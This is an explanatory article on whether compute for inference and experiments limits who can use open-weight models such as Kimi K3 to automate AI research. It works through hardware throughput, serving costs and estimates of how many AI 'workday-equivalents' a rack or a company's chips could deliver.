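# Inference compute as a limit on automated AI research with open-weight models

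## Open weights, running a model and automated AI research

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Automated AI research is research on AI in which AI systems choose, code, run and interpret the experiments with little human help. Once an open-weight model is good enough to do such research, anyone who downloads it can, in principle, automate AI research. However, running the model and its experiments requires computing capacity (compute), which is expensive and unevenly distributed. Access to compute may therefore determine who can use a freely available model for research.

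### What a download contains

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of word fragments, called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. A file of the weights and a short description of how the layers connect are enough to reproduce the model on any suitable computer.

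Anyone who has the model's weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows, where a copy is one running instance of the model working on its own task. The developer cannot see what copies on other people's machines do, limit their number or switch them off. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on new material or remove its safeguards, a risk that Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions.

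The weights file contains less than the label "open source" suggests. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves that label for models whose training data and code are also public, such as the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2. Most well-known releases do not meet this standard. Mozilla (2026), in *The State of Open Source AI*, checked sixteen notable releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the formal definition of open-source AI. This omission matters to a research organisation because the weights are the result of training, without a record of how the developer achieved it.

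Many releases also carry licence conditions. Kimi K3, published in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to it above a threshold of $20 million. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, requires a security review above $10 billion. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these terms. The terms mostly affect large businesses and would hardly affect a small organisation that ran one of these models for its own research.

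### Training, running and experimenting

As a rule of thumb, running a model requires about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training requires about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, and processing T tokens with the finished model takes about 2 × N × T. Many large models use a different part of the network for each token, so N is only a fraction of their total parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for each token, according to the Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

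Training a model is a large one-time expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, one chip would need about 460 years to train the model, and 2,800 chips would need two months. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free.

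Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the compute this uses. A model needs it for as long as it runs, and the total grows with the number of copies. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other organisations to host the model on their own chips. An actor can thus have a model's weights, and even have made them, but lack the compute to run as many copies as it would like. 问舟 points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, which all but rules out running even one copy on a single consumer graphics card.

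Experiment compute is used for test training runs and other trials of research ideas. Suppose a researcher thinks that changing a model's layers would reduce the compute needed for training. The usual test is to train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because an improvement in a small model may shrink or vanish in a big one. Every comparison requires training models, at six operations per parameter per token, and many of the ideas tested fail.

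So an actor that downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for inference and experiments. If the actor then discovers a better way to train models, it will usually have to pay to train one before the discovery is of much use.

In a Mozilla survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge in working with open models, more than named any other challenge. Developers who had stopped using open models complained of cost about as often as those who still used them, but they more often reported difficulty operating the models. These findings apply only partly to research, because the developers were building products, which often need only a modest number of copies of a model.

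### What AI systems do of AI research

AI research is a loop in which someone picks a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the results and picks the next question. At the end of 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) do much of the coding and take some part in every other stage.

Their coding is the easiest part to measure. The leading model solves 74% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). This is a Chinese news account of a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 63%. The evaluation group METR instead estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla puts this at about twelve hours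 for Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced with stronger models.

All of these set the task in advance, whereas a researcher has to decide which of many possible experiments to run on a limited number of chips, so none of them tests AI research itself.

### How far open models trail closed ones

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. It scores 337 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains for comparing models over time, according to Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and is the best publicly available closed model, meaning one that people can use only through its developer's service or a partner's. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, leads the American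 open models with 323. Other strong open models include GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook the last two on Artificial Analysis's main index in October, according to Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

Points on an index are hard to interpret, so analysts usually convert the gap into time by asking how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open model is now. Raschka put this lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the day its weights came out.

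Epoch AI smoothed out this sawtooth by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

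Mozilla's estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months is based on METR's task lengths. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. The length for open models doubles every 3.9 months in the same fit, which would close the gap in about eleven months if both trends held. That projection may be unreliable, and Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction.

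 Epoch AI's averages also point the other way: Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

凤凰网 explains that Hugging Face's range of two to five months comes from the AI World leaderboard, a composite ranking, and is the time between a closed model reaching a score and a leading open model reaching a similar one.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they draw on overlapping public tests and have some of the same gaps. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased. This matters a good deal for automated research because a laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own experiments. Four months is better read as a low estimate of the lag than a central one.

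The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, estimates it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven in a test of visual and spatial reasoning. Semafor reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. There is hardly any gap in software engineering, where GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solve 69% of DeepSWE, within five points of the leader. The gap is wide in scientific work, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and most of the open models tested score below 10%, according to 凤凰网. If AI research draws more on scientific skill than on coding, the general indices understate how far open models lag in the skills it requires.

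### The argument from scarce compute

A near-tie is a situation in which several actors have models of almost equal ability as AI research becomes automated. A lag of a few months points towards one, and open weights would seem to extend it to everybody. The argument that compute prevents this has four steps:

1. Weights capable of AI research become available to everyone.
2. Research at a meaningful scale needs many copies of the model and many experiments.
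3. Few actors hold the compute for these.
4. So few actors can use the weights for research that matters.

The first premise depends partly on timing. If the lag holds, open weights as capable as the first closed research model will come out some months after it, and closed models will have improved by then. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason. The premise also depends on companies continuing to publish weights and governments continuing to allow it. Mozilla notes that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

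The second premise would be false if a few dozen copies of a model, with a modest budget for test runs, could make discoveries comparable to those of a leading laboratory. The third would be false if many companies, universities and states could own or rent enough compute for research at a meaningful scale.

A fleet is all the model copies that one actor runs for research. Its size is the number of workday-equivalents it delivers per day, where one workday-equivalent is as much AI work as a skilled person does in eight hours, on tasks the AI can do. A small fleet delivers about 100 a day, a medium one 10,000 and a large one 1,000,000. Few would dispute that a large fleet takes more compute than most actors have, but people disagree about whether important research needs one or whether a medium or small fleet is enough.

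The second and third premises therefore hold or fail together. Let C be the compute that meaningful research takes, for inference and experiments combined, and let n(C) be the number of actors who hold at least that much. n(C) shrinks as C rises, and the argument holds only if C is high enough to keep n(C) small. If running a model comes to take less compute, C falls and n(C) rises, even if no actor gains any chips.

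How much scarce compute limits a developer depends largely on what it means for research to matter. If it means reaching a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can improve its own successors, falling costs let more actors reach that level every year, and scarce compute only delays them. It could also mean keeping pace with the leading laboratories. Those laboratories benefit from falling costs too, so a compute-poor developer, one with a tenth of their compute or less, could do far more research than before and still fall further behind.

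## What it takes to run a large open-weight model

Any actor that wants to use an open-weight model for research on its own chips needs at least a machine that can run the model, and for the largest models that machine is expensive. Running a second copy on the same machine costs far less than running the first, because all the copies share one set of weights. Both facts follow from how a model produces text.

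### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the input, which may include instructions, code and documents. All of the input is available from the start, so the chips can work on thousands of tokens at once. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the tokens before it.

Both stages use attention, which lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In an ordinary attention layer, every token gets a key, which determines how relevant it is to later tokens, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Keys and values do not change, so the software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recalculating them for each new token. Prefill creates the cache and decode adds one entry per token, so the cache grows with the length of the text.

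Large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips such as the H100 that do many calculations in parallel. A GPU has to read weights and cache entries from its memory before it can calculate with them, and it calculates much faster than it reads. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs can do up to 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on four-bit numbers but can read only 576 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, which is 1,250 operations for every byte. One token needs only four operations per byte at four bits per weight, because each byte holds two weights and each weight takes two operations.

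In prefill, the GPU processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic is the limit. In decode with a single request, it must read the weights again for each token, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

Batching makes decode more efficient by producing the next token for many requests at the same time, so the weights are read once for all of them. In a research fleet, these requests can come from different copies of the model. A hundred copies can share one set of weights in memory, with a separate KV cache for each. However, each copy runs more slowly as the batch grows.

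Because the two stages have different limits, many operators run them on separate groups of GPUs. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by the small hosting company Umans, explains that each stage performs worse when they share chips. NVIDIA publishes tested layouts for Kimi K3 that separate the stages and use 16 to 48 GPUs.

### Total and active parameters

Kimi K3 and most other large open models have a mixture-of-experts design, so they use only part of their network for each token. Most of their layers contain hundreds of blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, while the arithmetic for each token depends mostly on the number of active parameters, the ones used for that token.

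The table compares Kimi K3 with Kimi K2.6, the older Moonshot model that Epoch AI used in its calculation. The K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card and, for the size of the weights, from AMD (2026). The K2.6 figures come from Epoch AI, ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* and, for the attention heads, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025).

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
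| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts per layer, and number chosen | 384, 8 chosen | 896, 16 chosen |
| Attention heads | 64 | 96 |
| Longest context, in tokens | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Size of weights | about 0.5 TB | 1.56 TB |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of total and active parameters as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on text. K3's memory requirements should therefore be a good guide to those of K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model.

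### The smallest machine

At four bits per parameter, K3 would take up 1.4 TB. The published file is larger because the experts' weights come with extra scaling numbers, and the attention layers and other shared parts use 16 bits per parameter. By AMD's count, the experts account for 1,446 GB of the 1,561 GB total.

To run fast, the model needs all its experts in the GPUs' own memory, even though a token uses under 2% of the experts in a layer. The next token may need different ones, and the choice changes from layer to layer, so fetching experts from a disk would hold up every token.

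This sets a minimum machine size. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory between them, which is about 25 GB too little, as the cloud company Spheron points out. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves room for KV caches. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives the minimum as eight B300s or sixteen B200s. AMD ran the model on eight of its MI355X GPUs, which have about as much memory as B300s.

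Kimi K3 can also run on older or Chinese chips, but it takes more of them. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the instructions for a rival software package, lists setups with 16 H200s, 32 H100s or 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s that rent for $64 an hour in total, or about $560,000 a year.

The minimum number of GPUs has risen as open models have grown. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* guide uses four B200s to run each copy of that older model, a quarter of the number K3 needs.

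A machine that meets the minimum can still be inefficient. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) with fast links between them. When more chips share the experts, each chip holds fewer weights and has more memory left for KV caches, so batches can be larger. The links need to be fast because the chips exchange intermediate results at every layer.

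*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) simulates K3 running on 192 arrangements of servers and networks. Communication between chips took up 89% of the running time on average, and the slowest arrangement took nearly 16 times as long as the fastest. The average includes arrangements that no sensible operator would choose, so it is a poor guide to a typical installation, but the spread shows how much two machines with equally fast chips can differ in speed.

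### Output of a 72-GPU rack

Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second a GB200 rack could produce with Kimi K2.6. It assumed that each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and used B for the number of simultaneous requests. For each stage, it calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for reading and writing memory. It assumed that the two happen in parallel, so each stage takes as long as the slower one.

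In prefill, each input token requires:

- 2 × active parameters = 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion operations for the weights
- 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers = 2 × (128 + 128) × 8,000 × 64 × 61 ≈ 16 billion operations for attention

The rack does the first kind of operation at 720 × 10¹⁵ per second and the second kind, which uses eight-bit numbers, at half that speed. At these speeds, the arithmetic for an 8,000-token request takes about 1 millisecond (ms), so a batch of B requests takes about B ms. Reading the 500 GB of weights takes 0.87 ms regardless of batch size. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill for almost any batch.

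In decode, the rack must read the weights again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 ms in total. For each token, it must also read every request's KV cache of about 0.3 GB, which adds roughly 0.5 ms per request over the 1,000 tokens. Decode arithmetic takes at most 0.5 ms per request, so reading memory always takes longer.

Operators can use the idle arithmetic circuits during decode to start the prefill of the next requests, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a whole batch is then the larger of two totals:

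- arithmetic: 1.5 × B ms
- memory: 869 + 0.5 × B ms

These are equal when B is about 870. The whole rack would generate about 1,150 tokens a second for a single request, about 109,000 in total for a batch of 100, and about 667,000 for a batch of 870. Above that size, arithmetic is the limit, so adding requests slows each one without increasing the total.

The threshold of 870 is approximate. Epoch AI's formula for decode arithmetic gives 0.3 ms per request, but its total uses 0.5 ms. With 0.3 ms, the threshold would be closer to 1,100.

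Speculative decoding helps smaller batches. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, but only while memory is the limit. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. With vLLM's draft model for K3, each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens in coding and 2.6 in creative writing.

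With these techniques included, Epoch AI calculated a theoretical output of 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second for the rack. Real systems fall short of this because chips rarely reach their rated speed and spend time waiting for each other. Epoch AI therefore adjusted its calculation to match 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The best fit had chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. This lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second. The lower arithmetic speed alone would account for nearly all of the drop, as expected when arithmetic is the limit.

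The estimate is still an extrapolation because the fastest test runs used far fewer than 72 GPUs. The unadjusted model had also overestimated output in the test runs by a factor of five on average, though by less when output was high. The estimate applies only to a rack that is always full of short requests.

### The cost of long contexts

AI agents that write code or run experiments work with much longer inputs. A research agent may have to keep a large code base, its earlier steps and its experimental results in its input. Epoch AI used its adjusted model to estimate that all the GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens a second at 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion at 25,000 and 500 million at 128,000, a fortyfold drop from the shortest inputs to the longest.

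Most of this fall comes from processing more input for each output token. With 1,000 output tokens per request, the chips process nine tokens in total per output token in the short case and 129 in the long case, about 14 times as many. The remaining factor of about three comes mainly from attention, which takes 16 billion operations per input token at 8,000 tokens, a quarter of what the weights take, and 256 billion at 128,000 tokens, four times what the weights take.

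Long contexts also take up memory. K2.6's KV cache for a 128,000-token request is about 4.5 GB, so a GB200 rack has room for roughly 2,900 such requests once the weights are loaded.

The fortyfold fall is probably an overestimate for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent usually resends its long history at each step with a little added at the end. Operators can keep the KV cache from the previous step and run prefill only on the new part. Moonshot reports that its service reuses over 90% of input in coding work, and Umans measured 89.7% reuse on recorded agent traffic. In Epoch AI's formulas, reusing 90% of a 128,000-token input would cut the arithmetic several-fold, although reading the caches might then become the limit. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the saved caches spill over from the GPUs' memory into the server's ordinary memory and then onto disks,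 which are larger but slower.

Developers also design models to use less compute and memory on long contexts. *Read on Kimi-K2* explains that Moonshot gave K2 half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model, because doubling them would have added 83% to the arithmetic at 128,000 tokens for a small gain in quality. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of a growing KV cache. SGLang calculates that a million-token request needs about 27 GB on each GPU with K3's design and would otherwise need about 105 GB. According to 问舟, Kimi K3.1 Pro also replaces some of the remaining full-attention layers with a less resource-intensive kind. A calculation based on K2.6 may therefore overstate how much long contexts slow the newest models.

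### One slow copy or many efficient ones

A server with 2 TB of ordinary memory can hold K3's weights and run the model slowly, without large-memory GPUs. AMD's breakdown implies that producing one token for one user requires reading about 140 GB: 26 GB for the chosen experts and 114 GB for the parts that every token uses. If the server reads 500 GB a second, it can produce at most three or four tokens a second. K3 reasons at length before it answers, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about an hour and a half at that speed.

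Eight GB300 GPUs are much faster. vLLM measured 111 tokens a second for a single user, or 331 with speculative decoding. Sixteen GPUs reached only 118 and 370, so extra GPUs barely speed up a single copy, but they are useful for running many copies. With large batches, vLLM reports over 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, compared with about 14 per GPU for the single user without speculative decoding.

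The table gives rough costs based on these speeds, assuming that the server costs $30,000 and runs continuously for three years, and that a GB300 rents for $5 an hour, two and a half times Hyperstack's price for an H100. Prices for Moonshot's own service come from TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

| Way of running the model | Cost to start | Tokens per second for one user | Cost per million output tokens |
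|---|---|---|---|
| Server with ordinary memory | $30,000 | 3–4 at most | about $90, plus electricity |
| Eight GB300s, one user | $40 an hour | 111 | $100 |
| The same with speculative decoding | $40 an hour | 331 | $34 |
| 64 GB300s, large batches | $320 an hour | lower than for a single user | $0.70 |
| Moonshot's service (K3.1 Pro) | none | about 81 | $10, plus input |

The $0.70 is a best case because it assumes that the GPUs are always busy and that vLLM's figure counts only output tokens. If vLLM's figure also includes input tokens, or if contexts are long, the cost per output token could be many times higher. Even so, cheaper hardware does not make tokens cheaper. Per token, the slow server costs about as much as eight GPUs serving one user, and both cost far more than a full installation.

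Even Moonshot, a large provider, charges twice as much for a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast. For agents, though, input can account for most of the bill. At Moonshot's standard prices, a request with 128,000 input tokens, 90% of them reused, and 1,000 output tokens costs about six cents, of which output accounts for one cent.

An actor that needs only a few copies will therefore usually do better to buy tokens from a provider that can combine its requests with other customers'. Running its own copies makes sense if it has enough work to fill the machine, or if it is willing to pay more for secrecy and protection against being cut off. Umans found that a small installation can be fast but uneconomical. Its first set-up for K3 gave each user 50 to 64 tokens a second on agent traffic, but each unit could handle only two sessions at a time.

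## How many AI researchers a stock of chips can run

To find how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, divide the tokens the chips produce in a day by the tokens that a day's work takes:

N = T ÷ w

N is the number of workday-equivalents per day, T is the number of tokens the chips produce per day, and w is the number of tokens the model needs for one workday-equivalent. An operator can measure T on its own machines, but finding w is much harder because it requires comparing the model's work with a person's. Plausible values of w range from 240,000 tokens to more than 30 million.

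N differs from the number of copies running because the work a copy does in a day depends on how many tokens a workday-equivalent takes. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second around the clock makes 4.3 million tokens a day. That is about four workday-equivalents if each takes 1 million tokens, but only about half of one if each takes 8 million.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, October 2025) applied this method to OpenAI. It estimated that the company had enough inference compute for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. A digital worker here does the equivalent of one workday each day.

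They estimated T from OpenAI's chips and, separately, from its traffic. They put the company's inference compute at 480,000 of its 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e has the same peak arithmetic speed as one H100 chip. At 5% to 30% of peak speed, the inference chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

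The traffic estimate starts from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each. Adding 25% for businesses that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI again used two methods to estimate w. It estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, so eight hours of thought comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

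The other method uses GPT-5's performance on METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. At that rate, OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. The median of 7 million comes from combining both methods.

The METR figure is a better guide to research because it reflects what a model uses to do actual tasks. But eight hours on METR's tasks may be worth less than a researcher's workday. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its task lengths are closer to the time a new hire or outside contractor would need than to the time a professional who knows the project would need. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

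An older way to count digital workers divides the available compute by the compute of a human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations would support about 100,000 brains. That is about one-seventieth of 7 million. Epoch AI gives the difference as 500 times, which does not follow from its own numbers.

The brain-based count is so low because it assumes a brain does far more arithmetic than GPT-5. GPT-5 needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do the equivalent of a workday, at 100 to 600 billion operations per token. That comes to 8 × 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the estimated daily total for a brain is 18 to 1,000 times higher. Nobody knows how many operations a brain does, and a model may need more or fewer to do the same work. The brain-based count would become relevant if AI systems needed about as much compute as a brain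 to match human researchers.

OpenAI's stock of chips has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates it at 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. If the share used for inference and everything else stayed the same, the estimate of 7 million digital workers would rise to about 11 million. But OpenAI was using these chips to serve its customers, so it could run that many digital workers only by cutting those customers off.

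### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, released in April 2025, in which a fictional company automates its AI research during 2027. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts how many copies of its AI the leading company would run for research and how fast they would work. It assumes the company would use 6% of its compute to run them. The last two rows below convert the forecast into workday-equivalents, at 0.8 to 8 million tokens each.

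| | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running the copies | 400,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 430 |
| Model size, in parameters | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Tokens per day | 6 trillion | 22 trillion |
| Workday-equivalents per day | 0.7–7 million | 2.8–28 million |

Dean's summary gives a higher figure for the end of 2027, about a million copies at 500 words a second. That would be more than twice the output in the table.

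The forecast also shows how an operator can run fewer copies to make each one faster. Dean considered 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, each with 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 200 times its memory bandwidth. If each chip held its own set of weights and filled the rest of its memory with KV caches, the chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If each group of ten chips shared one set of weights and served only ten requests at a time, the chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, so the chips would produce far fewer workday-equivalents.

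Dean's forecast of OpenAI's total compute has held up well so far. The forecast average for 2025 was 1 million H100e, about midway between Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of that year. Another fourfold increase in 2026 would bring OpenAI to 6.8 million, close to the 7 million Dean expected the leading company to have in early 2027.

The number of copies for early 2027 looks too high for a model of that size. Dean calculated speeds from memory bandwidth and did not check whether the chips could do the arithmetic. At two operations per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model producing 69 million tokens a second would need 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second from each H100e. That is 86% of the theoretical maximum, even if the chips calculate with four-bit numbers at four times their 16-bit speed. The best fit to real tests of Kimi K2.5 was 65%. Dean also left out the work of processing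 inputs and assumed an average context of only 20,000 tokens per copy. The figures for late 2027 are less demanding because Dean expected the model to be five times smaller by then.

### From one rack to a research fleet

A compute-poor developer needs to know how much research it could get from a few racks, and a single rack is a convenient unit for this. Epoch AI's estimate of 500 million output tokens a second at 128,000 input tokens per request covers 48,000 racks of 72 GPUs, so each rack produces about 10,000. Over a day, that comes to:

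10,000 × 86,400 = 864 million output tokens

The rack delivers 108 workday-equivalents a day if each takes 8 million tokens, and 1,080 if each takes 0.8 million. So one rack can do the work of roughly 100 to 1,000 people on tasks the model can do. Even at the upper figure, at most about 290 copies could be writing at the same time, because Epoch AI assumed that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

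Dean rates Nvidia's B200 at 2.5 H100s, so a rack of 72 similar chips is about 180 H100e. The table scales the example up to the three fleet sizes.

| Fleet | Workday-equivalents per day | Racks | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 0.1–1 | 17–170 |
| Medium | 10,000 | 9–93 | 1,700–17,000 |
| Large | 1,000,000 | 930–9,300 | 170,000–1.7 million |

A small fleet needs at most one rack. At the low end, it needs about as much compute as eight B300s (about 20 H100e), the smallest machine that runs Kimi K3 well. A medium fleet would match the combined headcount of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10,000, including many who are not researchers. This fleet would take between 9 and 93 racks, but it would not match the staff's research output, partly because extra copies bring diminishing returns. At the high end, a large fleet would take as much compute as OpenAI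 had for all purposes at the end of 2025.

These figures cover only the running of the models. The fleet's experiments would need more chips.

The conversion to H100e also overstates how many tokens older chips can produce. The rack's GPUs can calculate with four-bit numbers, but H100s cannot, so 180 actual H100s would produce fewer tokens than the rack.

The rack delivers 0.6 to 6 workday-equivalents per H100e each day. Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI implies 5 to 50 with the same values of w, about eight times as many. The difference comes from T, which is an estimated 460 or so output tokens a second per H100e for GPT-5, compared with 56 for the rack. ChatGPT mostly handles short conversations, whereas the rack has to process 128 input tokens for each token it writes. Estimates based on chatbot traffic therefore overstate how many research agents the same chips could run.

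A rough global estimate supports the lower output. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, and estimates that the world's chips could support 6.8 million of them in early 2026. Writing at once, these agents would produce 680 million tokens a second, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 500 million for long contexts, although the two estimates cover different sets of chips. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers is for OpenAI alone, so its similarity to the 6.8 million is a coincidence.

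### How many tokens research work takes

The range of 0.8 to 8 million tokens comes from one model on one set of software tasks. Companies' own use of AI offers a rough check. Epoch AI calculated that Meta's employees used about 1 million output tokens each per day. Some of Apple's software engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, plus the input tokens they require. These people use AI alongside their own work, so the figures do not show how much AI it would take to replace a workday, but they suggest that w is more likely to be in the millions than in the hundreds of thousands.

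In the best test, which used an actual research problem, METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors and other evidence that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, and it valued their time at $150 an hour. It found that an agent and a person would have made equal progress at a budget of about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, counting the cost of the agent's experiments as well as its tokens.

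At these budgets, by definition, eight hours' worth of progress costs $1,200 whether it comes from the agent or a person. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which leaves $120 to $360 for inference. At $5 per GPU-hour, the rack's tokens would cost about $10 per million, so this would buy 12 to 36 million output tokens. The rack would therefore deliver only 24 to 72 workday-equivalents a day.

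That may be too pessimistic. The prices of closed models include a profit. If the profit is about half the price, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI, the rack would deliver about twice as many. METR also thinks its set-up was inefficient. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the human effort, in which case the agents' progress would be worth more hours and w would be lower.

| Basis for w | Tokens per workday-equivalent | Workday-equivalents per rack per day |
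|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 3,600 |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million | 108–1,080 |
| Eight hours at 100 tokens a second | 2.9 million | 300 |
| Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun | 12–36 million | 24–72 |

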